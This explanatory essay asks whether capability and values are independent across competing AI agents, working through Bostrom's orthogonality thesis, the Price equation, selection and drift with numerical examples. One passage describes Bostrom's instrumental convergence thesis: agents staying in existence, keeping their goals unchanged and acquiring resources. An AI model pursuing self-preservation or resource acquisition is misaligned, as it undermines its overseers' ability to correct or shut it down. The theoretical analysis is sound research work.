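# Are capability and values independent across a population of competing AI agents?

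## How does the question differ from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through many steps of its own choosing, with little human supervision. Most agents consist of a large language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agent products. To be included, a system had to have autonomy, meaning that it does most of a task without input from its user. It also had to pursue complex goals, which in practice meant that one high-level instruction could reliably set off at least three tool calls. Finally, it had to be able to change something outside the conversation, for instance by writing to a computer, and to handle vague instructions and new tasks.

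An agent's capability is how well it performs tasks across many domains, whatever it is trying to achieve. Its values are the things it is disposed to pursue or protect for their own sake. Neither definition requires the agent to be conscious. Benchmarks measure capability fairly directly, but researchers have to infer values from behaviour and can get them wrong. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article on who should be responsible for harm done by AI, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that two running copies of a model may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one.

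The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about how capability and values can combine in a single agent. A separate question is whether knowing an agent's capability helps predict its values in a population of agents that compete and leave copies.

### Agents as a population

Biologists usually name three conditions for evolution by natural selection, following Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. These conditions don't require genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies them to legal systems and car designs as well as to AI agents. AI agents differ in their algorithms, data and computing resources, and new versions derive from old ones. Agents that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace their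 rivals.

The vocabulary carries over with small changes. An agent's fitness is the expected number of copies or successors it leaves, or the growth of the resources it controls. Selection is the change in a population's make-up caused by systematic differences in fitness. Inheritance is the tendency of successors to resemble the agents they derive from; without it, an agent's success would not affect what later generations are like.

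An AI can be copied exactly, by starting another instance of the same weights (the numbers that training produces), or with modifications, by fine-tuning it (training it further). Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced such descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One IBM language model had 146 recorded derivatives across five generations. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, which suggests some inheritance. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations among these models are fast and mostly run in common directions, unlike the random mutations of textbook biology. They compared traits such as licence, language and task, taken from each model's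 metadata and documentation, so the study doesn't show how faithfully values pass from parent to descendant.

Agents can also pass on improvements they acquired after they were built, which animals mostly cannot do. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this "Lamarckian" inheritance alongside ordinary selection. Agents compete for customers and for the computing power they need to run. People do much of the choosing. Developers decide which model to build on, and companies decide which one to deploy.

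### Bostrom's claim about possible agents

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, which corresponds to a value in this discussion. For example, a brilliant system might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach.

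The argument depends on what Bostrom means by intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A planner takes its goal as given. It searches for a good plan in the same way whether the goal is to cure malaria or to pile up paperclips, and the search favours neither goal.

Bostrom defends the thesis against the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and be moved by them to act well. His first reply draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. But the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate action by themselves, an extremely intelligent agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might never form those beliefs. Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it falls on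 a Tuesday. Even if this man is irrational, he could be an excellent planner, which is the only ability the thesis requires.

Bostrom concedes some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system cannot hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong goes further and calls the thesis false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to store or consult. To reject the rest of the thesis, he argues, a sceptic would have to believe that for some goal, a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive would fail to design an efficient algorithm that pursues it. That is hard to believe, so this is a good argument that efficient agents with such goals can exist.

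Bostrom's orthogonality thesis establishes only that certain agents are possible. As the wiki entry *Orthogonality Thesis* explains, the claim is that the space of possible designs contains at least one agent with the given goal. The entry also describes a strong form, which adds that such an agent need be no more complicated or defective than the goal itself requires. Even the strong form leaves open which designs people will want to build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to produce.

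The orthogonality thesis is a modest claim, but according to the philosopher Müller, it supplies a premise that the case for existential risk needs, namely that superintelligent AI is not bound to be ethical. If it were, it would pose no such risk.

Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, limits how different such agents would look from outside. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources. A paperclip maximiser and a guardian of human welfare could both have reason to acquire computing power, and an observer who saw only this behaviour could not tell which was which.

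Most of Bostrom's examples assume an agent without serious rivals. He warns that strategic considerations among powerful agents complicate matters in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". In a competing population, for example, an agent whose goals others can inspect may gain by changing those goals. It might come to value keeping its commitments as an end in itself, so that others will trade with it.

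### What independence would mean

Take all the agents that exist at some moment and draw one at random. Write p(capability, values) for the probability that the draw has a given level of capability together with given values. Population-level independence is the claim that, for every level of capability and every set of values,

p(capability, values) = p(capability) × p(values).

Equivalently, p(values | capability) = p(values), so learning how capable an agent is does not change the probability that it has any particular values.

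Suppose that 400 of 1,000 agents are highly capable, and that 300 of the 1,000 hold value A and the other 700 hold value B. If capability and values are independent, the number of highly capable agents with value A is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 120, and the other cells are calculated the same way. The second row of the table has the same totals but distributes the agents differently among the cells.

| Population | High, A | High, B | Low, A | Low, B | A among the capable | A among the rest |
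|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 120 | 280 | 180 | 420 | 30% | 30% |
| Dependent | 40 | 360 | 260 | 340 | 10% | 43% |

Every combination of capability and value exists in both populations, so both are consistent with Bostrom's thesis. In the dependent population, however, an agent's capability is substantial evidence about its values, with a correlation of about −0.36 between high capability and value A. Bostrom's thesis requires only that every combination be possible, whereas independence determines how many agents have each combination once the totals for each capability level and each value are known. The thesis therefore doesn't entail independence, and it could be entirely correct in a world where capable agents almost never held value A. If competition weeds out certain minds, that makes them rare but not impossible, so the appeal to selection that some critics make doesn't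 refute the thesis.

Even perfect independence among today's agents would not prove Bostrom's thesis, which also covers values and levels of capability that no existing agent has. If some agents are highly capable and some hold value A, independence implies that some highly capable agents hold value A, because the product of two positive numbers is positive. But if no existing agent holds value C, its probability is zero and the equation reduces to 0 = 0 at every level of capability, so independence doesn't show whether a capable agent with value C could exist. The same is true of levels of capability that no agent has yet reached.

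In a finite population, the equation can rarely hold exactly. If 40% of agents were highly capable and only one agent held some unusual value, independence would require 0.4 highly capable agents with that value. In practice, the claim of independence has to mean that departures from the equation are no larger than chance would produce.

Independence is also stronger than a lack of correlation. Suppose values lie on a scale from −1 to +1, the less capable agents split evenly between the two ends, and the highly capable agents all sit at 0. The correlation is zero because the average value is the same in both groups, but anyone who knows that an agent is highly capable also knows that its value is 0. Most values have no natural order, so correlation along a single scale is not defined for them, but independence is, because it requires only categories that an observer can count.

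### How "possible" came to mean "likely"

The word "orthogonal" has added to the confusion, because many people who work with statistics use it to mean "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three claims that people make under the name "orthogonality thesis". The "motte" is Bostrom's claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is theoretically possible. It is the easiest to defend, and people retreat to it when one of the other two is challenged. The "inner bailey" is the claim that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, so caution is wise. The "outer bailey" is the claim that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so alignment, the task of giving AI the goals people intend, is extremely unlikely to succeed.

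The essay's author ran two small polls on how people interpret the orthogonality thesis. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents took it to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility, though an early comment had probably influenced them. The author guesses that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis read it as a claim of independence, and these polls don't support a much more precise estimate.

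The published examples are stronger evidence. The essay quotes a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues that cites Bostrom for the view that an intelligence's goals are "essentially arbitrary". A later version of *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* adds a borderline case from Christian Tarsney, who first describes the thesis as denying any intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals, then as the weaker claim that high capability does not guarantee any particular goals. Even Armstrong's abstract attributes to Bostrom the idea that goals and intelligence are "independent of each other", although in the paper Armstrong declines to argue that they vary freely and argues only that the agents in question can exist. Some commenters on the essay doubted that anyone well informed makes the mistake. Another admitted that, until then, they had believed the orthogonality thesis was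 the main reason researchers worry about AI.

The essay is right that showing something is possible does very little to show that it is likely. But its outer bailey combines two separate claims, that capability and values are independent and that misalignment is likely. Independence does not make misalignment likely, because it doesn't constrain how common each value is. If 990 of the 1,000 agents hold value A, independence means that 396 of the 400 highly capable agents hold A and four don't. If A is concern for human welfare, this population satisfies independence and is overwhelmingly friendly. Concluding that misalignment is likely requires a further premise, that agents get their values by something like a random draw from an enormous space of goals. Steven Byrnes made much the same point in the comments. He accepted something like "no statistical relationship" across all possible intelligent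 algorithms, but thought it much less likely that human programmers would build an AI with a randomly selected goal. Armstrong also expects designers to aim at a narrow target.

The same distinction applies to the essay's reasons for expecting a relationship. Perhaps the most important, according to the essay, is that most developers want AI with human-compatible motivations and may find it about as easy to build as any other kind. If this holds equally for weak and strong systems, it raises the share of friendly agents at every level of capability, and capability and values remain independent. They would become dependent only if the effect varied with capability, for example because the laboratories with the strongest models also took the most care. The essay also suggests that an AI might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some genuine sense of social responsibility.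 This would be dependence in the strict sense, because agents without that value would lack a skill, and few agents would be both highly capable and indifferent.

### What should be counted

The 1,000-agent example assumes that it is clear what counts as one agent, which is not true for AI. *The Pando Problem* takes its name from a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that share one root system and could count as one organism or as thousands. An individual AI might likewise be a single conversation, a trained model with all its conversations, a family of successive versions, or a character. One set of weights can support several characters, and with enough fine-tuning a character could probably move to a different set of weights. Arbel and colleagues add the example of a swarm, in which an assistant launches seventeen copies of itself to fix a home internet connection,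 and it is unclear whether there is now one agent or eighteen.

Whether capability and values are independent can depend on whether we count models or running copies. Suppose the independent population in the table consists of 1,000 models, and every highly capable model runs as ten copies while every other model runs as one. There are then 1,200 highly capable copies with value A and 2,800 with value B, while the other copies include 180 with value A and 420 with value B. Value A still has 30% of each group. Now suppose that only the highly capable models with value B run as ten copies, perhaps because customers prefer them. The number of highly capable copies with value A drops to 120, and the other counts stay the same. Value A now has 4% of the highly capable copies and 30% of the rest, so capability and values are strongly dependent across copies even though they are still independent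 across models.

If capability and values are independent across models, they stay independent across copies if and only if the average number of copies per model is the product of one factor that depends only on capability and another that depends only on values. The same rule applies when models are weighted by computing power. It also applies to change over time, with fitness replacing the number of copies, and the Price equation gives an exact account of this kind of change.

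Shared ancestry causes a different problem. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents rely on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. The agents are therefore much closer to three observations than to 30, at least for any value that the underlying model passes on. The dependent population in the table could come from two lineages of 500 agents each. In one lineage, 80% of agents are highly capable and 10% hold value A, with the two properties independent, which gives 40, 360, 10 and 90. In the other, no agent is highly capable and half hold value A, which gives 0, 0, 250 and 250. Together these add up to the figures in the second row. Capability and values are not linked within either lineage, so the whole correlation arises because one developer happened to build more capable agents and to instil value A less often.

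Agents could also be counted by their goals. Bostrom suggests that software minds able to copy themselves and swap memories might be best told apart by their final values. Arbel and colleagues want the law to group AI entities that share a coherent set of goals, so that penalties fall on whatever is pursuing those goals. Grouping by goals makes sense for deterrence, but it is a poor way to measure how common different values are, because a million copies with one goal would count the same as a single agent with another.

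Which of the remaining units to use depends on the question. Counting models is suited to studying what training tends to produce, provided the count adjusts for models that share an ancestor. Counting running copies gives a better picture of the agents people will meet. Computing power and other resources are probably the best measure for predicting which values will prevail, since one system that controls a data centre may matter more than thousands of small ones on phones.

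## When does selection leave the distribution of values unchanged?

Selection leaves the distribution of values unchanged when agents with different values have the same average number of successors. Independence between capability and values helps but isn't enough, because a value can raise or lower its holders' number of successors for reasons unrelated to capability. The mathematics comes from evolutionary biology and uses little more than averages.

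### The Price equation

The basic equation for selection, which George Price published in 1970, splits any change in the average of a trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else.

For agent i, let q_i be its share of the population, w_i its fitness and z_i its trait. Mean fitness is w̄ = Σ q_i w_i, and the mean trait is z̄ = Σ q_i z_i. The trait can be a position on some scale of values, or it can be 1 if the agent holds value A and 0 if it doesn't, in which case z̄ is the share of the population that holds A.

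After one round of copying, the successors of agent i make up this share of the new population:

q_i′ = q_i w_i / w̄

Write z_i′ for the average trait among those successors. The mean trait has then changed by

Δz̄ = Σ q_i′ z_i′ − Σ q_i z_i.

Adding and subtracting Σ q_i′ z_i gives

Δz̄ = Σ (q_i′ − q_i) z_i + Σ q_i′ (z_i′ − z_i).

In the first sum the shares change while every trait stays fixed. Substituting for q_i′ turns it into Σ q_i (w_i/w̄ − 1) z_i, which is the covariance of fitness and trait divided by mean fitness. The second sum is the average difference between successors and parents, with more weight on parents that leave more successors. Writing E for an average over the original population and Δz for the difference between successor and parent, the Price equation is

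Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

The change in a trait's mean equals a selection term plus a transmission term. The selection term is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to have more successors. The transmission term is zero when successors resemble their parents exactly. Suppose 30% of agents hold value A, and A doesn't affect how often agents are copied, but a tenth of the successors of agents with A hold B instead. The selection term is then zero and the transmission term is −3 percentage points, so transmission bias can change a population's values without selection.

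The derivation does not involve genes. Price wrote that the mathematics applies "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general", and *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) quotes this remark at the start of its own derivation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the same equation before modeling AI systems that design their own successors. The shares q_i can be shares of models, of running copies, or of computing power, since *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) allows some individuals to carry more weight than others.

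Some biologists think that this generality makes the equation empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner accepts that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing, but argues that a completely general definition of selection is still useful. Both points apply here, because the equation shows exactly what must be zero for selection to leave values unchanged but gives no reason to think that it is zero. Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* that the equation also doesn't explain what determines fitness. Any conclusion about AI agents therefore depends on assumptions about why some of them leave more successors than others.

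If w_i counts the successors that agent i actually left, the covariance includes the effects of luck. Gardner removes these by treating fitness as the expected number of successors, and this discussion does the same. The calculations below therefore describe a population large enough for luck to average out. In smaller populations, drift changes the shares even when selection doesn't.

### Why independence can protect values

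Now make three assumptions. An agent's fitness depends only on its capability, capability and values are independent, and successors inherit both faithfully. Write c for capability, v for values and w(c) for the fitness of an agent with capability c. After one round of copying, the proportion of agents with capability c and values v is

p′(c, v) = p(c, v) × w(c)/w̄.

Because capability and values are independent, p(c, v) equals p(c) × p(v), so

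p′(c, v) = [p(c) × w(c)/w̄] × p(v).

Add this up over all levels of capability. The terms in square brackets sum to 1, since w̄ is the sum of p(c) × w(c), and what remains is

p′(v) = p(v).

Every value keeps the share it had. Summing over values instead shows that the bracket is p′(c), the new distribution of capability. So p′(c, v) = p′(c) × p′(v), and capability and values are still independent. The same argument applies to every later round.

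The result covers the whole distribution of values, not just the average. If three agents in 1,000 hold an unusual value, three in 1,000 will still hold it after selection. The result also holds however strong the competition is. If customers abandoned all but the most capable 1% of agents, the survivors would have the same mix of values as the agents they displaced. Average fitness keeps rising whatever happens to values. Harris shows this by substituting fitness for the trait, which gives a version of a theorem by the geneticist R. A. Fisher: without mutation, mean fitness grows each round by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If 40% of agents leave two copies and the rest leave one, mean fitness rises from 1.4 to about 1.57 in one round.

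Two of the assumptions can be weakened. Capability needn't be inherited faithfully, which matters because successors of AI agents are often more capable than their parents. The result still holds if agents improve at the same rate whatever their values, because the chance of moving from one level of capability to another then affects only the bracket, and p(v) still factors out. Fitness may also change from round to round as markets change, and may depend on which rivals are present, as long as equally capable agents have the same fitness in any given round.

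### The general condition

To drop the assumption that only capability matters, let w(c, v) be the fitness of an agent with capability c and values v. The average fitness of all agents that hold v is

W(v) = Σ p(c | v) × w(c, v),

where the sum runs over levels of capability. If successors inherit values faithfully, then

p′(v) = p(v) × W(v)/w̄.

The distribution of values stays the same if and only if W(v) = w̄ for every value present in the population. Values are called neutral when this condition holds. In the replicator equation, which Cremer and colleagues use to follow a population through time, a type likewise becomes more common when its fitness is above average and less common when it is below.

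Equal average fitness across values is a stronger requirement than zero covariance between fitness and position on a scale of values. Suppose agents differ in how they weigh present users against future generations, from −1 (only present users count) to +1 (only future generations count). There are 250 agents at −1, 500 at 0 and 250 at +1. The moderates at 0 leave two copies each and the extremists at either end leave one, so the next round has 250, 1,000 and 250 agents. The covariance between fitness and position is zero and the mean stays at 0, but the moderates grow from half of the population to two thirds. Biologists call this stabilising selection, and Phillips and Arnold (1989) contrast it with directional selection, which shifts the mean. If the extremists left two copies each and the moderates one, the mean would still be 0, but the moderates would shrink to a third of the population.

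The Price equation can detect such changes if applied to the right quantity. Frank notes that the trait may be a squared deviation from the mean, so that its average is the variance. In the example with successful moderates, the covariance between fitness and the squared deviation is −0.25. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.5 gives about −0.17, which is the fall in the variance from 1/2 to 1/3. A full check for neutrality sets z to 1 for the holders of one value and 0 for everyone else, and repeats this for each value. Each covariance is p(v) × (W(v) − w̄), and all of them must be zero. One check is enough if there are only two values. With many values, an auditor who tracked only the average score of AI models on some scale could miss the disappearance of every minority view.

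### Four populations of 1,000 agents

The earlier example of 1,000 agents illustrates how independence differs from neutrality. In each population below, 400 agents are highly capable and 300 hold value A. Two copies replace each highly capable agent, and one copy replaces every other agent. In two of the populations, holding A also reduces the number of copies by a fixed percentage.

| Population | High, A | High, B | Low, A | Low, B | Mean copies, A | Mean copies, B |
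|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 120 | 280 | 180 | 420 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Dependent | 40 | 360 | 260 | 340 | 1.13 | 1.51 |
| Independent, A costs 10% | 120 | 280 | 180 | 420 | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| A's holders more capable, A costs about 18% | 180 | 220 | 120 | 480 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The share of agents that hold A then develops as follows.

| Population | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
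|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Dependent | 30% | 24.3% | 19.1% | 15.3% | 10.0% |
| Independent, A costs 10% | 30% | 27.8% | 25.8% | 23.8% | 13.0% |
| A's holders more capable, A costs about 18% | 30% | 30% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 10.3% |

The independent population behaves as the proof requires. After one round there are 1,400 agents, of which 420 hold A.

In the dependent population, A's share falls even though holding A doesn't reduce the number of copies an agent leaves. A highly capable agent leaves two copies whether it holds A or B, but only 40 of A's 300 holders are highly capable, compared with 360 of B's 700. As a result, 340 of the 1,400 successors hold A. The decline slows as highly capable agents come to make up nearly all of the population, because nearly all agents then leave the same number of copies. A's share levels off at 10%, which was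 its share among highly capable agents at the start.

When A reduces its holders' copies by 10%, A declines even though capability and values are independent, so independence is not enough to keep the distribution of values unchanged. Capability and values also remain independent as A declines. After one round, A is held by 27.8% of the highly capable agents and 27.8% of the rest, so a test for independence alone would not detect the decline. This depends on the reduction being proportional. If A instead reduced every holder's copies by a fixed 0.14, its overall share would still fall to 27.8%, but it would be held by 28.5% of the highly capable agents and 26.9% of the others, because 0.14 copies is a larger fraction of the total for agents that make fewer copies.

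Unlike the decline in the dependent population, this one continues toward zero. Even a 1% disadvantage per round would reduce A's share from 30% to 13.6% in 100 rounds. Disadvantages that small are hard to detect by experiment. One study of yeast measured more than a hundred mutations that had accompanied successful ones and classed about 80% as neutral. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* suggests instead that most mutations are slightly harmful, but by less than the usual growth tests can detect. An AI value that looks neutral in a short trial could likewise carry a disadvantage too small for the trial to detect.

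The last population shows that independence isn't necessary for neutrality either. In it, 60% of A's holders are highly capable, compared with 31% of B's. If holding A didn't reduce the number of copies an agent makes, A's share would rise from 30% to 34.3% in one round. A reduction of about 18% cancels this advantage, so both groups average 1.31 copies and A stays at 30%. But the balance lasts for only one round. Selection raises the proportion of highly capable agents to 75% among A's holders and 48% among B's, which shrinks the relative advantage of A's holders. Each of them still makes 18% fewer copies, so A then declines, slowly at first.

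Nobody could have predicted that decline from the mean alone. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains that the Price equation gives the change in the mean over one step, but the next step depends on the full distribution, which the equation doesn't track. So evidence that values are neutral now doesn't establish that they will stay neutral.

If each type of agent has a fixed fitness w and successors inherit everything faithfully, selection leaves the distribution of values unchanged in every round only when the whole distribution of fitness, and not only its mean, is the same for each value. This is because the share of value v after n rounds is proportional to its original share times the average of wⁿ among its original holders, and these averages must match across values for every n. In the last population, mean fitness is 1.31 for both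 values, but the best agents with B leave 2 copies and the best agents with A leave only 1.64. In the long run, the descendants of the best agents with B therefore make up almost the whole population.

Selection can stay neutral between values even when capability and values are linked. Suppose agents that hold A were better at chess than other agents but otherwise the same, in a market where nobody paid for chess. An agent's capability would then be some evidence about its values, but its fitness would be independent of them, so A would keep its share indefinitely.

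### Direct effects and associations

A value can change in frequency because it affects its holders' success, or because its holders happen to differ in some other way that does. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters*, separates the two by regression. Applied to the 1,000 agents, his formula makes the gap in mean copies between A's holders and B's equal to

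(difference in the proportion highly capable) × (copies gained by being highly capable) − (copies lost by holding A).

The product is the effect of the value's association with capability, and the final term is the value's direct effect at a given level of capability. In the dependent population, the association contributes −0.38 copies and the direct effect is zero. In the independent population where A carries a 10% penalty, the association contributes zero and the direct effect is −0.14. In the population that stays balanced for one round, the association contributes 0.29 × 0.94, or +0.27, and the direct effect of −0.27 offsets it.

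A trait with a drawback can therefore spread if it goes along with something useful enough. In one of Frank's examples, a warmer body burns more energy, but warmer animals may react faster to predators. Sunshine might cause both the warmth and the quick reactions, by heating the animal and helping it to see, or warmth might speed up the muscles directly. The condition for a higher body temperature to spread in the next generation is the same either way. As *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) stresses, the covariance in the Price equation does not specify causes.

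The reason A is rare among capable agents matters again once someone tries to make it more common. If A is rare only because the most successful developer didn't try to instil it, that developer could add A to its next model without making the model less capable. But if A itself makes agents worse at their work, adding it would reduce the model's capability, and selection would work against the change.

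A trait that doesn't affect fitness can still spread if it is linked to one that does. In *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974) considered a useful mutation that arises on a single chromosome. As it spreads, the neutral gene variants next to it spread too, and their rivals become rarer. Recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, gradually breaks the link. Maynard Smith and Haigh calculated that in a population of a million, a rival variant would fall to about 1.4% of its original frequency if the mutation raised fitness by 10% and recombination separated the two genes once in 10,000 times. Many microbes reproduce without recombination. According to *How does adaptation sweep through the genome?*, their entire genome is linked, so a winning clone spreads all of its genes. Copying an AI model is closer to this second case, because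 the copy has both the skills that won customers and whatever values the same weights produce, unless someone retrains it.

Hitch-hiking makes the assumption of independence fragile. Suppose one more agent joins the independent population. It holds B and, because of a technical breakthrough, leaves four copies each round. At the start, A's share is still 30.0%, and no statistical test could distinguish the population from an independent one. A's share falls to 8% after ten rounds and 0.4% after fifteen, even though B did nothing to help its holder and the breakthrough just happened to appear in an agent that held it. Independence can therefore keep the distribution of values unchanged over many rounds only if it holds among the most capable agents, where chance departures from it are largest because there are so few of them.

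The same reasoning applies to whole lineages. In the earlier example of two lineages that make up the dependent population, the average agent leaves 1.8 copies in the lineage where 10% hold A and one copy in the lineage where half do. The next round has 90 holders of A among 900 agents from the first lineage and 250 among 500 from the second, or 24.3% overall, as before. When Price's equation is applied to these groups, all of the covariance is between the lineages. A's share falls because one developer's agents outsell the other's, even though holders of A do as well as the other agents within each developer's range.

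The standard way to separate direct effects from associations in real data is a method that Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Selection on Multiple Traits* introduces it with two correlated traits, only one of which influences fitness. *Visualizing genetic constraints* (2013) gives the example of a population in which only short animals breed. The breeders will also be lighter than average, although weight didn't affect which animals bred, so comparing them with the rest would suggest selection on weight. Lande and Arnold's method regresses fitness on both traits at once, which would give weight a coefficient of zero.

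For AI agents, the equivalent would be to regress the number of deployments on capability and values together. The coefficient on values would estimate their direct effect only if the regression included everything else that affects deployment and varies with values, such as price, speed and the developer's marketing. A value's popularity among successful agents is, alone, weak evidence that it helped them succeed. Geneticists face the same problem with yeast. Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016), in *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*, warn that a mutation found in a successful lineage wasn't necessarily useful, since even a harmful one can reach high frequency alongside a beneficial one. They therefore deleted or amplified nearly every gene in the yeast genome, one at a time, and measured how each change affected growth in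 competition. The corresponding experiment with AI would be to train versions of a single model that differ only in their values and let them compete for the same work.

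## If selection does not act on values, what decides which values prevail?

Even if such an experiment found that values have no effect on how many successors an agent leaves, the mix of values could still change a great deal. It would depend on which values the first successful agents happened to have (called a founder effect in biology), on luck in which agents leave successors (called drift in biology), and on what designers change between versions (transmission bias, the second term of the Price equation).

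### Chance in a neutral population

The Wright–Fisher model, the usual model of drift, works like drawing beans from a bag. *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* lists the steps: pick an individual at random, put a copy of it in the next generation, return the original to the bag, and repeat until the new generation is as large as the old one. Every individual has the same chance at every draw, but some leave several copies and others none.

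Suppose a share p of N agents holds value A. The expected share in the next generation is still p, but the actual share has variance p(1 − p)/N. If three agents out of ten hold A, the next generation has exactly three holders only 27% of the time and none about 3% of the time. A value that has disappeared cannot return without redesign, so the share keeps changing at random until either every agent holds A or none does. *Structural Drift* points out that the expected number of copies stays constant throughout.

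The main result of the theory is that A becomes universal with probability p, because its final share can only be 0 or 1 and the expected value of that share is p. *Population genetics* (2024) gives a more intuitive version. Each of the N individuals present at the start has the same chance, 1/N, of becoming the ancestor of the whole population, so a value held by three individuals out of ten has a 30% chance of becoming universal.

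In *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, Kimura (1962) derived the result from a more general formula, which also covers organisms that reproduce by copying themselves. He also showed that if a variant's advantage fluctuates at random from one generation to the next and averages zero, its chance of taking over still equals its starting share. A cautious disposition that customers seek out after an accident and avoid during a boom could be neutral in this sense.

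Drift also uses up variation at a predictable rate. Measure variation as the probability that two agents picked at random hold different values. Two agents in the new generation have the same parent with probability 1/N, and in that case they agree. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two random agents of the previous generation were. Expected variation therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/N) per generation, and it halves after

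ln 2 / −ln(1 − 1/N)

generations. That is about 7 generations for N = 10 and about 693 for N = 1,000. If a generation of AI models lasted six months, half of the variation among ten lineages would be gone in little more than three years, while a thousand lineages would take almost 350 years to lose as much.

In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), Kimura concluded that most of the DNA changes that had spread through mammal species were almost neutral and had spread by chance. Biologists had regarded drift as a minor influence because most species have so many members. Kimura estimated from differences between the proteins of various mammals that a mammal species replaces one letter of its DNA about every two years. An earlier estimate by J. B. S. Haldane had implied that selection could replace a gene variant only about once in 300 generations without killing an intolerable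 number of animals. Kimura's conclusion became the neutral theory of molecular evolution. Biologists still dispute how many mutations are neutral, but they agree on the mathematics of how neutral mutations spread.

### When chance outweighs selection

Few AI values are likely to be exactly neutral, so it matters how large a difference in fitness must be for selection to outweigh chance. Suppose agents with value A leave 1 + s successors for every one that other agents leave. Selection then changes A's share, p, by about s × p(1 − p) per generation. In a population of N agents, drift usually takes a number of generations comparable to N to make a value extinct or universal. Over N generations, selection changes A's share by roughly N × s × p(1 − p), which is small unless N × s is close to 1 or larger. As a rule of thumb, chance therefore outweighs selection when the difference in fitness is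 below roughly 1/N.

For a population of N agents that reproduce by copying, Kimura's formula gives A's chance of becoming universal as

u = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

The table applies it to a value that 30% of agents hold at the start and that costs its holders 1% of their successors.

| N | Generations until variation halves | 1/N | A's chance if neutral | A's chance if it costs 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
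| 10 | 7 | 10% | 30% | 28% |
| 100 | 69 | 1% | 30% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 693 | 0.1% | 30% | less than one in a million |

A 1% handicap barely matters among ten lineages but is fatal among a thousand. The threshold is gradual, since A still has a 13% chance in the middle row, where the handicap equals exactly 1/N.

Chance can eliminate useful values too. Kimura credits Haldane with the approximation that a new variant with a small advantage s, held by one individual in a large population, has a probability of only about 2s of taking over. A value that raised fitness by 5% but had appeared in only one agent would disappear about nine times out of ten. If the advantage fluctuates, a variant can be lost even after many individuals hold it. In one of Kimura's examples, the average advantage is a tenth of its variance, and a variant that starts at 1% of a very large population has about a 3% chance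 of taking over.

### Counting lineages instead of copies

The Wright–Fisher model assumes that each draw is independent. Copies of an AI model are not independent, because a developer that withdraws the model removes them all at once. A million copies of one model therefore count as a single draw, and the population size, N, should be the number of separately formed sets of values. If lineages differ in size, a better value for N is 1 divided by the probability that two agents picked at random belong to the same lineage.

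Hugging Face (2026) hosts more than two million public models, but most of the adapted ones descend from a few families. Constellation Research quotes the platform's August 2026 figures: 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, and 82,506 derived from Google's models. Two models picked at random from these three groups would descend from the same company's models about 39% of the time, so the effective number of lineages is 2.6. Fortune (2026) reports a higher figure from Alibaba, more than 300,000 derivatives, which would make the concentration greater. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, many more organisations released open models in 2025, yet the share of fine-tuned models built on five families grew.

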